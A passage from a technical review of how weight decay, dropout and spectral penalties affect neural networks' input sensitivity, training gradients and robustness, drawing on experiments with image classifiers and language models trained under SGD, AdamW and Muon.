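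Test accuracy followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, weight decay raised VGG16's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% under SGD and from 83.9% to 89.8% under K-FAC. ResNet32 gained 1.2 percentage points under SGD and 5.4 under K-FAC.

### Weight decay against a tuned Jacobian penalty

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) compared weight decay and a Jacobian penalty more fairly, because both were tuned on separate validation data. The Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy in every case, especially when training data were scarce. A four-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits reached 96.0% with the Jacobian penalty and 94.0% with weight decay. With 50,000 digits, the figures were 99.35% and 99.10%. Weight decay evidently does not provide all the benefit of penalising the Jacobian, but this comparison covered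 only accuracy, so it does not show how much either method lowered sensitivity.

They did measure Jacobians in another experiment, using networks whose weight matrices had rows of fixed length. This also fixed each matrix's Frobenius norm, which weight decay normally shrinks. They trained networks of two to five layers and several widths on 5,000 MNIST digits. As the networks became deeper and wider, the product of the Frobenius norms grew, but the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the training images fell. On the test images, this maximum rose with depth.

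The Jacobian norms on the training images may have fallen without the logits becoming less sensitive. These Jacobians include the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. The softmax is almost flat when a prediction is very confident, and the deeper networks classified their training images with near-maximal confidence.

### Before or after the softmax

With two classes, the softmax multiplies the derivative of the difference between the logits by p(1 − p), the same factor that shrinks the dropout penalty on confident examples. This factor is small whenever the prediction is confident, even if it is wrong. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian after the softmax and found misclassified images whose norms were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

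Across thousands of fully connected networks, Novak and colleagues found that a lower average Jacobian norm went with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The study compared such things as true and random labels, large and small batches, and different activation functions, but it did not vary weight decay or dropout. It therefore did not test whether these regularisers work by lowering sensitivity, though people sometimes take it as support for that idea.

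Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, tested dropout but not weight decay. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and measured the change in the logits of a four-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional one. Dropout lowered both this sensitivity and the test loss. Batch normalisation and max pooling also lowered both, and batch normalisation had a particularly large effect.

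This seems to conflict with the 60% rise that Hoffman and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, but the two experiments used different initial weights and different measures of sensitivity. The networks in the 2020 study started from standard normal weights, which are far larger than usual and make a network extremely sensitive before training begins. Forouzesh and colleagues average the changes in the ten logits and then take the variance, so they measure how much the mean logit moves. Adding the same number to every logit moves the mean without changing the probabilities or the decision. A network could therefore appear insensitive on this measure while the differences between its logits, which determine the decision, remained very sensitive.

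The two groups also disagree about whether to measure the Jacobian norm before or after the softmax. Forouzesh and colleagues compared four kinds of VGG and residual network, and found that the norm's correlation with test loss was 0.41 when measured before the softmax and 0.12 when measured after it. For their own sensitivity measure, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.38. Novak and colleagues found that the norm was less predictive before the softmax than after it. A likely reason is that Forouzesh and colleagues were predicting test loss, while Novak and colleagues were mostly predicting the gap in accuracy. As Forouzesh and colleagues point out, dividing a classifier's outputs by α leaves its accuracy unchanged, but divides its test loss by roughly α and their sensitivity measure by α². Networks with large logits would therefore tend to have both high loss and high sensitivity, even if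 they were no less accurate.

### Small Jacobians and stable decisions

The same argument applies to every logit Jacobian in this section. Dividing all the logits by ten divides the Jacobian by ten but moves no decision boundary. For example, dividing the last layer's weights and biases by ten in the unregularised LeNet would reduce its norm from 32.9 to 3.29, below the 4.6 of the network with the L2 penalty, but an attacker would need exactly the same change to the image as before.

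Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, and weight decay limits that growth. Some of the sevenfold reduction on MNIST could therefore come from smaller logits.

A better measure divides the margin by the Jacobian norm. Here the margin is the correct logit minus the largest of the others. Suppose that the spectral norm of the Jacobian is at most B everywhere near an example. An input change of length r then moves the vector of logits by at most rB, and the difference between any two logits by at most √2 × rB. The decision cannot change until this reaches the margin, so

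distance to the decision boundary ≥ margin / (√2 × B)

With a margin of 10 and B = 4, the distance is at least 1.77. Dividing the logits by ten gives a margin of 1 and B = 0.4, and the answer is still 1.77. Sokolić and colleagues proved a bound of this kind and used it to motivate their penalty. (Their formula multiplies the margin by √2 instead of dividing by it, which makes the guaranteed distance twice too long.)

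None of these studies reports this ratio for networks trained with and without weight decay or dropout. Sokolić and colleagues give margins and Jacobian norms separately, and only for the networks with fixed row lengths. Hoffman and colleagues give norms without margins, as do Zhang and colleagues.

The closest substitute comes from Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*. They define the ratio, with the Lipschitz constant in place of B, but list the analysis of margins as future work. They do, however, report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images for which a verification method can prove that no change up to a given length alters a correct prediction. For fully connected networks on MNIST and changes of length up to 1, the results were:

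| Decay coefficient | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

Rescaling the logits can't explain the rise in certified accuracy. Dividing the last layer by 2.56 would reduce the Lipschitz constant from 102.6 to 40.1 but leave certified accuracy at 58.3%. Weight decay must have changed the network in some other way, which is the best sign in these studies that it affects sensitivity through more than scale. But the true gain in robustness may be smaller than the table shows. The verification method, interval bound propagation, computes a range of possible values for each unit and overestimates that range when large positive and negative weights cancel. If decay reduces such cancellation, more proofs will succeed even for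 inputs on which the network was already robust. The strongest decay also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

Hoffman and colleagues' other tests don't depend on the scale of the logits either. They drew two-dimensional slices of the input space around MNIST digits, coloured by predicted class. Without a regulariser, the regions had ragged edges. The L2 penalty smoothed the edges but did not reliably move them further from the digit, whereas the Jacobian penalty did. The pictures show only a few slices, but they suggest that the L2 network's much smaller Jacobian did not give it correspondingly wider margins for error. When they added random noise to the test digits, the Jacobian penalty also preserved accuracy better than the L2 penalty or dropout.

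Their attack experiments are less informative about weight decay, because every MNIST network they attacked already had both the L2 penalty and dropout. Adding the Jacobian penalty made these networks more resistant than adding adversarial training did, although that training used very small perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel. The Jacobian penalty also helped on CIFAR-10 against noise and against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest input change that causes an error. Results against projected gradient descent were mixed when they combined the penalty with adversarial training. On ImageNet, with one run per setting, the penalty helped against attacks but made no visible difference to accuracy under noise.

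Hoffman and colleagues found that the Jacobian penalty could typically double the distance needed to fool a network before accuracy suffered much. On MNIST, the Jacobian norm with all three regularisers was about a quarter of the norm with the L2 penalty alone. The two figures don't come from a matched comparison, but a fourfold fall in the norm with only a twofold gain in distance would be expected if the margins had also shrunk.

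## Training gradients under weight decay and dropout

Zhang and colleagues found that networks without batch normalisation had smaller Jacobians when trained with weight decay. Most current networks have normalisation layers, and the size of the weights just before such a layer has no effect on what the network computes. Weight decay still improves these networks, but largely by changing the training gradient.

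### Rescaling the weights before a normalisation layer

Take a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W and passes the result, z = Wx, to layer normalisation. Halving W halves every entry of z, and also the mean and standard deviation that the normalisation subtracts and divides by. The output is the same as before at every input, and so are the loss and the input-output Jacobian. The usual name for this property is scale invariance. (It is very slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a tiny constant to the variance.)

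The training gradient does change. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to z at one example. By the chain rule,

training gradient for W = δxᵀ

gradient of the loss with respect to x = Wᵀδ

Halving W doubles the effect that a given change in z has after normalisation, so δ and the training gradient both double. In the second formula, the doubled δ cancels the halved W, so the gradient with respect to x stays the same. The gradient norms that engineers plot to monitor a training run are norms of the training gradient, so they don't measure sensitivity to inputs.

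Multiplying scale-invariant weights by c divides their training gradient by c. The gradient is also perpendicular to the weights, because moving along the weight vector changes only its length, which does not affect the loss.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out what this means for the L2 penalty. Training can lower the penalty as far as it needs to by shrinking the weights, without making the function any simpler. The penalty does affect how fast the weights change direction. If the weights have length r, their gradient is 1/r times what it would be at length 1, and a step of a given size turns them through an angle 1/r times as large. Each SGD step therefore changes their direction in proportion to α/r², where α is the learning rate. This quantity is the effective learning rate, and halving the weights quadruples it. Adam removes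 the dependence on the gradient's size, which leaves α/r.

### The balance between decay and updates

In the usual implementation of SGD, each step multiplies the weights w by 1 − αλ and subtracts α times the training gradient g. (Here λ is the coefficient that the learning rate multiplies, written λ′ earlier for the L2 penalty.) Since g is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives

new ‖w‖² = (1 − αλ)²‖w‖² + α²‖g‖²

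The decay shortens the weights and the gradient step always lengthens them. Without decay, the weights keep growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. With decay, their length can settle where the two effects cancel. Setting the new length equal to the old one, and dropping the tiny term in α²λ², gives

‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/α)

van Laarhoven analysed this balance, and Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, wrote it as a ratio. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio settles at 0.1. Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 raises the target to 1.

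That tenfold rise comes partly from smaller weights and partly from larger gradients. If the gradient at unit weight length stays the same, the weights shrink by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) and the training gradient grows by the same factor. Each step still turns the weights by a smaller angle, about α‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2αλ) radians, which falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

At equilibrium, the speed at which the weight vector turns depends on the product of the learning rate and the decay. Van Laarhoven's paper gives the effective learning rate as √(α/λ), which conflicts with its own formula for the weight norm. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a small batch-normalised network, the best learning rate under SGD was inversely proportional to the decay, as the product rule predicts. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the decay coefficient had almost no effect, except at large values.

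Defazio checked the ratio in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The formula predicts a ratio of about 0.045 for these settings. The layers started with different ratios and quickly converged to the predicted one.

Convergence is much slower at low learning rates. Near the balance point, the remaining gap in the squared length shrinks by a fraction of about 4αλ per step. With a decay of 0.0005, closing most of the gap takes about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 500,000 at 0.001. A training run can easily end before the ratio reaches its final target.

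### Reproducing the benefit without weight decay

If weight decay helps normalised networks through the effective learning rate, setting that rate another way should give the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100, where decay raised accuracy under SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. They trained a network without decay, but after each epoch rescaled each convolutional layer's weights to the norm they had at the same point in a network trained with decay. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged, but training this way closed almost the whole accuracy gap. Adding decay to the output layer closed the rest.

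In experiments that applied decay to only some of the layers, most of the benefit came from the layers with batch normalisation, where decay does not constrain the function. Applying decay to the output layer, where it does constrain the function, made little difference. Without any decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold over the first 50 passes.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, replaced decay altogether. They kept the length of each unit's weight vector fixed and set the average angle through which it turned at each step, using the angle that their formula for AdamW predicts at equilibrium. The learning rate and other settings were the same as in the original runs:

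| Task | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, controlled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Small vision transformer on ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), loss | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |
| The same model, longer run, loss | 2.94 | unstable | 2.93 |

Light tuning raised the vision transformer to 72.5%. The method failed at first on a translation task, where the original decay was so weak that the weights never came near equilibrium, but tuning fixed that. These results are good evidence that the benefit does not require the weights to shrink.

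Kosson and colleagues also offer an explanation for AdamW's advantage over Adam with an L2 penalty. Under AdamW, the equilibrium angle depends only on the optimiser's settings, so all layers turn at about the same speed. With the L2 penalty, the angle also depends on the size of each layer's gradients. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the fastest layer turned about thirty times as fast as the slowest. When they forced the layers to turn at equal speeds, the two methods reached about the same accuracy.

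Language models behave similarly, although standard transformers are not scale-invariant. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of the same size with decay of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They then trained without decay, but changed the learning rate α at each step so that α/‖w‖ matched its value in one of the runs with decay. The loss followed that run throughout. This worked only in float32, because in bfloat16 the models without decay diverged midway.

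The size of the final weights can't explain the benefit in image classifiers either. D'Angelo and colleagues trained several ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay and different starting learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same value. The networks ended with the same weight norm and training loss, but the runs that had started with large learning rates had the lowest test errors.

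Training with decay can still change a normalised network's Jacobian. Rescaling a given network leaves its Jacobian unchanged, but decay also alters the path of training, which can lead to a different function. This may partly explain why decay made Galloway and colleagues' batch-normalised digit classifier so much harder to fool. The experiments in this section do not measure any such indirect effect.

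### Gradients that grow late in training

Weight decay often makes the training gradient larger by the end of a run. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them*, found this in a ResNet18 under SGD, Adam and AdamW, and in a VGG16 with and without batch normalisation. Including the penalty's own gradient made no noticeable difference.

Scale invariance can't explain the result for the VGG16 without batch normalisation. Xie and colleagues doubted more generally that the effective learning rate was the explanation, because small weights don't necessarily produce large gradients. They proved that an upper bound on the gradient norm rises with the decay coefficient, but the gradient could stay well below that bound.

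D'Angelo and colleagues' work suggests another explanation. Like the input gradient, a classifier's training gradient at one example is a transposed Jacobian times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, but this Jacobian is of the logits with respect to the weights. Weight decay limits the growth of the logits, which keeps that difference further from zero and the training loss and gradients higher. In their ResNet18 experiments on Tiny-ImageNet, runs with a larger product of learning rate and decay had a larger derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, but a smaller Jacobian with respect to the weights. The training gradient could therefore grow while the outputs became less sensitive to the weights.

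Xie and colleagues regard large gradients at the end of training as a sign of poor convergence and generalisation. Their method weakens weight decay when the gradients are large. Compared with AdamW, it lowered test error from 5.08% to 4.91% for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and from 22.99% to 21.76% for a ResNet34 on CIFAR-100. But the gradient norm is an unreliable sign of these problems in a normalised network, because halving the weights doubles the gradient without changing the network's predictions.

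Defazio studied a sharper rise in long runs. The gradient norm of a 120-million-parameter language model more than doubled towards the end of 200 billion tokens of training, while a run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect. The equilibrium formula accounts for it. As the schedule lowers the learning rate, the target ratio √(2λ/α) rises, and the actual ratio follows with some delay. Defazio's correction multiplies the decay coefficient by α/α_max, where α_max is the highest learning rate in the schedule. The target becomes

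‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/α_max)

which no longer changes during training. In the example with a decay of 0.0005, it stays at 0.1 when the learning rate falls to 0.001.

AdamC, a corrected version of AdamW, removed most of the rise in the language model's gradient norm, kept the weight norm much steadier and gave a lower loss. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SGD, the same correction removed the sudden rise in gradient norm at the end of training but not the slow increase throughout, so the formula evidently explains only part of the growth.

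Later measurements confirm the pattern, though the size of the rise varies. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tracked the attention query, key and value matrices in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The norms of these matrices rose and fell with the learning rate, and their gradients grew late in training as the weights shrank. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the gradient norm changed by only 25% under AdamW after warm-up and was nearly constant under AdamC. Under an optimiser without a learning-rate schedule, it more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was steadier with a weight decay of 0.002.

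The lower loss under AdamC could come from a steeper effective learning-rate schedule rather than from the smaller gradients. In the same example, when the learning rate falls a hundredfold, the weights at equilibrium turn ten times more slowly under ordinary decay and a hundred times more slowly with the correction.

Results with Muon support this reading. Muon's steps stay the same size as the gradient grows, but the same correction still helped when Apte (2026) applied it to Muon in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*. With the correction, a 932-million-parameter language model reached the original run's best loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer. Apte attributes the gain to the corrected decay fading as the learning rate falls, whereas constant decay keeps pulling the weights away from the minimum of the loss. Both runs started with the same decay coefficient, so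 the corrected run had less decay in total, which may account for some of the gain.

### Where scale invariance fails

Whether shrinking some of the weights changes the function depends on where they are in the network:

| What shrinks | Does the function change? |
|---|---|
| One unit's weights just before batch normalisation | No |
| One unit's weights just before layer normalisation | Yes, unless the whole matrix shrinks equally |
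| A layer's learned gains and shifts, with a ReLU and another normalised layer after them | No, if they all shrink equally |
| The gains of the last normalisation layer | Yes |
| The embeddings in most transformers | Yes |
| The output layer | Yes |

People commonly exempt gains (the learned scales) and biases from decay, so decay normally affects only the output layer and the embeddings directly. Decay on the output layer shrinks the logits and their Jacobian, but as in the earlier LeNet example, shrinking the whole layer by the same factor doesn't change any decision.

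In most current transformers, each residual block normalises its input and then adds its output to the unnormalised signal, which starts out as the token embeddings. Halving only the embeddings changes the function, because they become smaller relative to what the blocks add. But if the blocks have no output biases and the last matrix in every block shrinks by the same factor as the embeddings, the whole signal shrinks by that factor and the final normalisation cancels the change. Decaying all these weights together can therefore still act through the effective learning rate.

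Many matrices in a transformer do not feed directly into a normalisation layer, so their gradients need not be perpendicular to their weights. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, argues that the balance holds without perpendicular gradients, as long as updates are unrelated to the current weights on average. The squared weight norm under AdamW then still settles in proportion to α/λ, and making the decay coefficient proportional to the learning rate keeps it steady. Chou found that this rule gave stable weight and gradient norms with another optimiser, Scion, and improved performance.

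Chou's direct test of the perpendicular argument is less convincing. After each AdamW update of a small vision transformer, Chou rescaled every layer to remove the growth in weight norm from the perpendicular part of the update. Weight and gradient norms hardly changed, and accuracy on ImageNet was 77.15% instead of 77.45%. But momentum makes each update resemble the previous ones, which are already part of the weights. By Chou's formula, with the common momentum of 0.9, the perpendicular part of a single update accounts for only about one nineteenth of the growth in the squared norm, so removing it should make little difference even if the perpendicular argument is right.

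### Dropout and the direction of the gradient

Dropout also changes the training gradient, at least in some vision models. In *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet with a dropout rate of 0.1 to one trained without dropout. The gradients were smaller with dropout, but the weights moved further from their starting point.

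Liu and colleagues explain this by the direction of the gradients. They computed gradients on many random batches and measured (1 − cos θ)/2 for each pair, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This value is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 0.5 when they are perpendicular. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, gradients from different batches pointed in more similar directions with dropout than without it, so successive steps cancelled each other less.

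The optimiser is probably also part of the explanation. These models were trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that a uniform change in their size barely affects its steps, but more consistent gradients make the steps larger. It is therefore less surprising than it would be under SGD that the weights travelled further despite smaller gradients.

Liu and colleagues then compared each batch's gradient with the gradient over the whole training set, which they computed with dropout switched off. Early in training, the gradients with dropout were closer to this reference. Averaged over the first 1,500 steps, dropout reduced the error in direction by 14% with AdamW, 9% with plain SGD and 7% with SGD with momentum. In a different transformer, Swin-F, the reduction was 17%. After about 1,000 steps, dropout made the gradients less accurate.

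This reversal reflects two opposing effects. Dropout adds error to the gradient, both because the average gradient of networks with missing units can differ from the full network's and because the random masks add noise, which Wei and colleagues found could improve small language models. Dropout also apparently reduces the variation between batches, and early in training this reduction seems to exceed the added error, though Liu and colleagues do not establish why.

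"Dropout Reduces Underfitting" proposes applying dropout only early in training. Compared with training without dropout, this lowered a small vision transformer's final training loss from 3.443 to 3.394 and raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 74.3%. Dropout throughout training raised the loss to 3.885 and lowered accuracy to 67.9%. Early dropout may not help language models, since Liu, Bauer and Manning found that it was worse than no dropout in single-pass pretraining.

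Smaller training gradients under dropout do not imply a smaller input-output Jacobian. A batch's training gradient can shrink because the errors are smaller, the outputs depend less on the weights, or the gradients of different examples cancel. In Hoffman and colleagues' image classifiers, dropout lowered the Jacobian norm on one dataset and raised it on the other.

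## Spectral limits compared with weight decay, from image classifiers to transformers

Weight decay lowers a layer's largest stretch only by shrinking the whole layer. Other methods penalise or limit the largest stretch directly. Comparing them with weight decay shows how much amplification weight decay still allows. The comparison also matters for current language models, because the Muon optimiser turns weight decay into a limit on the largest stretch.

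### Penalising only the largest singular value

A matrix's singular values, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so the penalties on one layer are

weight decay: (λ/2) × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

spectral penalty: (λ/2) × s₁²

Yoshida and Miyato (2017) proposed the spectral penalty in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. They argued that weight decay can destroy useful information about the input because it shrinks every direction, whereas their penalty shrinks only the direction that the layer stretches most. The 1000-by-1000 identity matrix and the rank-one matrix compared earlier have equal weight decay penalties, but the spectral penalty is 1,000 times larger for the rank-one matrix.

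The spectral penalty still does not solve the problem with depth. In a chain of single weights, each layer has only one singular value, so the penalty is identical to weight decay.

Yoshida and Miyato estimate the largest singular value with little computation by multiplying a vector by W and then by the transpose of W, which turns the vector towards the direction W stretches most. The earlier 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a spectral norm of 3, but it stretches the vector (1, 0) by a factor of only 2.24. One round of multiplication turns (1, 0) into (5, 4), which the matrix stretches by a factor of 2.98. One round per training step was enough in practice, because each step starts from the vector the previous step found.

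For convolutional layers, Yoshida and Miyato arrange the kernel's weights as a matrix and penalise that matrix's spectral norm, which is slightly different from the layer's largest stretch. For example, a 3×3 kernel with all nine weights equal to 1/3 becomes a single row with spectral norm 1, but away from the edges it makes an evenly grey image three times as bright.

### Accuracy at two batch sizes

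Yoshida and Miyato compared four ways of training: no regulariser, weight decay with λ = 0.0001, adversarial training, and the spectral penalty with λ = 0.01. They used CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, and STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. The table gives test accuracy:

| Network and data | Batch size | None | Weight decay | Adversarial | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 88.4% | 90.4% |
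| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 62.7% | 66.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 69.7% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% | 69.7% |

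With batches of 64, weight decay and the spectral penalty each did better in two of the four cases. With batches of 4,096, the spectral penalty did better in all four, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points.

Part of the spectral penalty's advantage with large batches may come from weight decay that was too weak. Batches of 4,096 give 64 times fewer steps per pass over the data than batches of 64, and the learning rate was only ten times higher, so the same coefficient shrinks the weights about six times less per pass. The spectral penalty weakens by the same factor, but Yoshida and Miyato used one coefficient per method across all settings, so either coefficient may have been poorly suited to large batches.

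They also measured the gap between training and test accuracy once test accuracy had passed a set threshold. According to the paper, the spectral penalty gave the smallest gap everywhere except on STL-10. But the paper's figures also show an exception for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with small batches, where the gap was 9.5 points with the spectral penalty and 8.0 with weight decay. With large batches, the gap was 5.1 points with the spectral penalty and 11.1 with weight decay.

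### What each penalty did to sensitivity and to the weights

During training, Yoshida and Miyato tracked the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient's length on test images rose with the gap between training and test accuracy, while its length on the DenseNet's training images fell as the gap grew. They concluded that sensitivity on test data is what matters for generalisation, and that penalising the weights is a good way to reduce this sensitivity because the penalty applies at every input.

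This evidence is weaker than a measurement of the Jacobian because the gradient of the loss also depends on the prediction error. As the network fits its training images, the two curves could separate even if the Jacobian were the same size on both sets.

Yoshida and Miyato plotted the singular values of one weight matrix from the DenseNet and say the others looked similar. Without a regulariser, a few singular values were much larger than the rest. Weight decay made all the singular values smaller but left the distribution just as skewed, as one would expect from multiplying every weight by the same factor. Adversarial training had a similar effect. The spectral penalty produced a flat distribution with a low maximum.

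DenseNets normally use batch normalisation. When a weight matrix comes just before a normalisation layer, weight decay mainly changes the effective learning rate, whereas lowering the matrix's largest singular value relative to the others generally changes the network's function.

The networks trained with the spectral penalty were less sensitive to their inputs and generalised best, but they were the most sensitive to changes in their weights, as measured by the curvature of the loss. Yoshida and Miyato's explanation is that a given change to the weights matters more when the weights are small.

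### From penalties to limits

A penalty only discourages a large singular value. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, instead tested ways of keeping each matrix below a limit chosen before training. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 8, 6 and 1 and the limit is 4. The main methods would change them as follows:

| Method | Effect | Singular values afterwards |
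|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, until the largest reaches 4 | Multiplies all by the same factor | 4, 3, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | Divides the whole matrix so that the largest is 4 | 4, 3, 0.5 |
| Spectral hammer | Sets only the largest to 4 | 6, 4, 1 |
| Spectral cap | Lowers every value above 4 to 4 | 4, 4, 1 |

Spectral normalisation scales down the whole weight matrix, as weight decay does, but in one step rather than gradually, so it also weakens directions that were already within the limit. The spectral hammer changes only the largest singular value, which can leave another above the limit. Spectral capping lowers every singular value that exceeds the limit and leaves the rest unchanged.

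Computing singular values exactly at every step would be slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials. Replacing W with W − cWWᵀW keeps its singular directions but changes each singular value s to s − cs³. Their "soft cap" does this, then applies the map s + cs³ to the result. With c = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while a value of 0.1 changes by only about three parts in a million. At each step they choose the smallest c that cancels the most growth one update could cause.

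### How Muon turns weight decay into a limit

The soft cap requires a bound on how much one update can increase the spectral norm, and Muon provides one. Muon keeps a running average of the training gradients for each weight matrix, then replaces all of the average's singular values with 1 to get a matrix O. It changes the weights by −αO, where α is the learning rate. Because O has a spectral norm of 1, this update can raise the spectral norm of the weights by at most α.

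Let w be the spectral norm of a weight matrix. With the form of weight decay in which the learning rate multiplies λ, each step gives

new w ≤ (1 − αλ)w + α

Growth and shrinkage balance when

w = w(1 − αλ) + α

which simplifies to αλw = α, so w = 1/λ. A matrix that starts below this value can never exceed it. If a matrix starts above it, each step removes at least a fraction αλ of the excess. With the usual decay of 0.1, the limit is 10 for every matrix, whatever the learning rate. Newhouse and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Pethick and colleagues with the same observation.

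Rewriting the update gives another way to see the limit:

new W = (1 − αλ)W + αλ × (−O/λ)

With weight decay, each Muon update produces a weighted average of the current weights and a matrix whose spectral norm is 1/λ, so weights with a spectral norm of at most 1/λ stay within that limit. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang used this to show that Muon with weight decay is a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for minimising a function inside a fixed region.

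Without weight decay, the spectral norm of weights trained with Muon can grow without limit. *MuonGS* gives an example in which the loss is e raised to the sum of the weight matrix's diagonal entries and the weights start at a negative multiple of the identity. Every update pushes the weights further in the same direction, and the steps never shrink because Muon discards the size of the gradient. If the weights start at minus the identity and the learning rate is 0.01, their spectral norm is 101 after 10,000 steps. With a decay of 0.1, it levels off at 10.

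Spectral norms also grow in real models. *Muown* (2026) followed a 500-million-parameter transformer trained with Muon and traced the growth to the rows of the matrices. When the row lengths stayed at their starting values, the steady increase disappeared. The paper proposes controlling the rows directly, partly because weight decay can slow early training.

AdamW gives no comparable guarantee. Adam keeps each entry of its update at roughly 1 or less, but the spectral norm also depends on how the entries are arranged. A 1000-by-1000 matrix of ones and minus ones has a spectral norm of about 63 if the signs are random and 1,000 if they are all the same. The balancing argument therefore limits each weight to roughly 1/λ, but the matrix's spectral norm could still be near 1000/λ, which is 10,000 at the usual decay of 0.1. Plain SGD gives no limit in advance, because the gradient can be any size.

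The decay schedule also affects the limit under Muon. Apte's correction multiplies λ by α/α_max, which changes the limit to α_max/(αλ). With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 at the highest learning rate and 1,000 once the learning rate has fallen a hundredfold. The steps are so small by then that the weights may never get close to the limit, but it is no longer fixed.

### How a limit of 10 compounds

A limit of 10 on each matrix allows a plain ten-layer network to amplify its input by 10¹⁰, and a fifty-layer network by 10⁵⁰. Ruling out amplification would require a limit of 1, which under Muon means a weight decay of 1, ten times the usual value.

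Residual connections make the worst case larger. If no block amplifies at all, each connection can still double a change, and 24 of them can multiply it by about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues avoid this by replacing the sum of a block's input and output with a weighted average:

(1 − 1/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x)

where N is the number of residual connections. With this change, blocks that do not amplify make a network that does not amplify. But if each block contains two matrices with a norm of 10, its gain can reach 100. Each of 24 connections can then amplify a change by 23/24 + 100/24, or about 5.1, and all 24 together by about 10¹⁷.

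### A matched pair of image classifiers

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser, the learning rate and the method of controlling the weights. Whether weight decay or spectral normalisation controlled the weights, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW did. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the strict 1/λ limit may be the reason. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison using only Muon, spectral capping and spectral normalisation gave lower Lipschitz bounds than weight decay, and their accuracy was within one percentage point of its accuracy.

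To see whether a lower bound means more robustness, they attacked two of the CIFAR-10 networks, each about 45% accurate. One used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 and had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8. The other used Muon with a soft cap of 3 on each matrix and no weight decay, and had a bound of 15.2. The bounds differ by a factor of 500, but with three matrices in each network this takes only an eightfold difference in the typical norm of a matrix. (Newhouse and colleagues measure inputs and outputs by their root-mean-square entry. In terms of ordinary length, as used for the earlier bounds, the figures are about 435 and 0.87.)

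The capped network lost accuracy more gradually than the AdamW network as perturbations to 2,000 test images grew, and fooling it took larger changes. It gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, but this probability fell more slowly under attack. Smaller logits alone can't explain the difference in accuracy.

The pair shows that a large reduction in the bound can come with a real gain in robustness. It does not isolate the effect of the cap, because the networks also differ in their optimiser and weight decay. Isolating it would require attacking a network trained with Muon and weight decay but no cap. Both networks also had low accuracy for CIFAR-10, on which Yoshida and Miyato's VGG networks reached about 90%.

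### Transformers with a guaranteed bound

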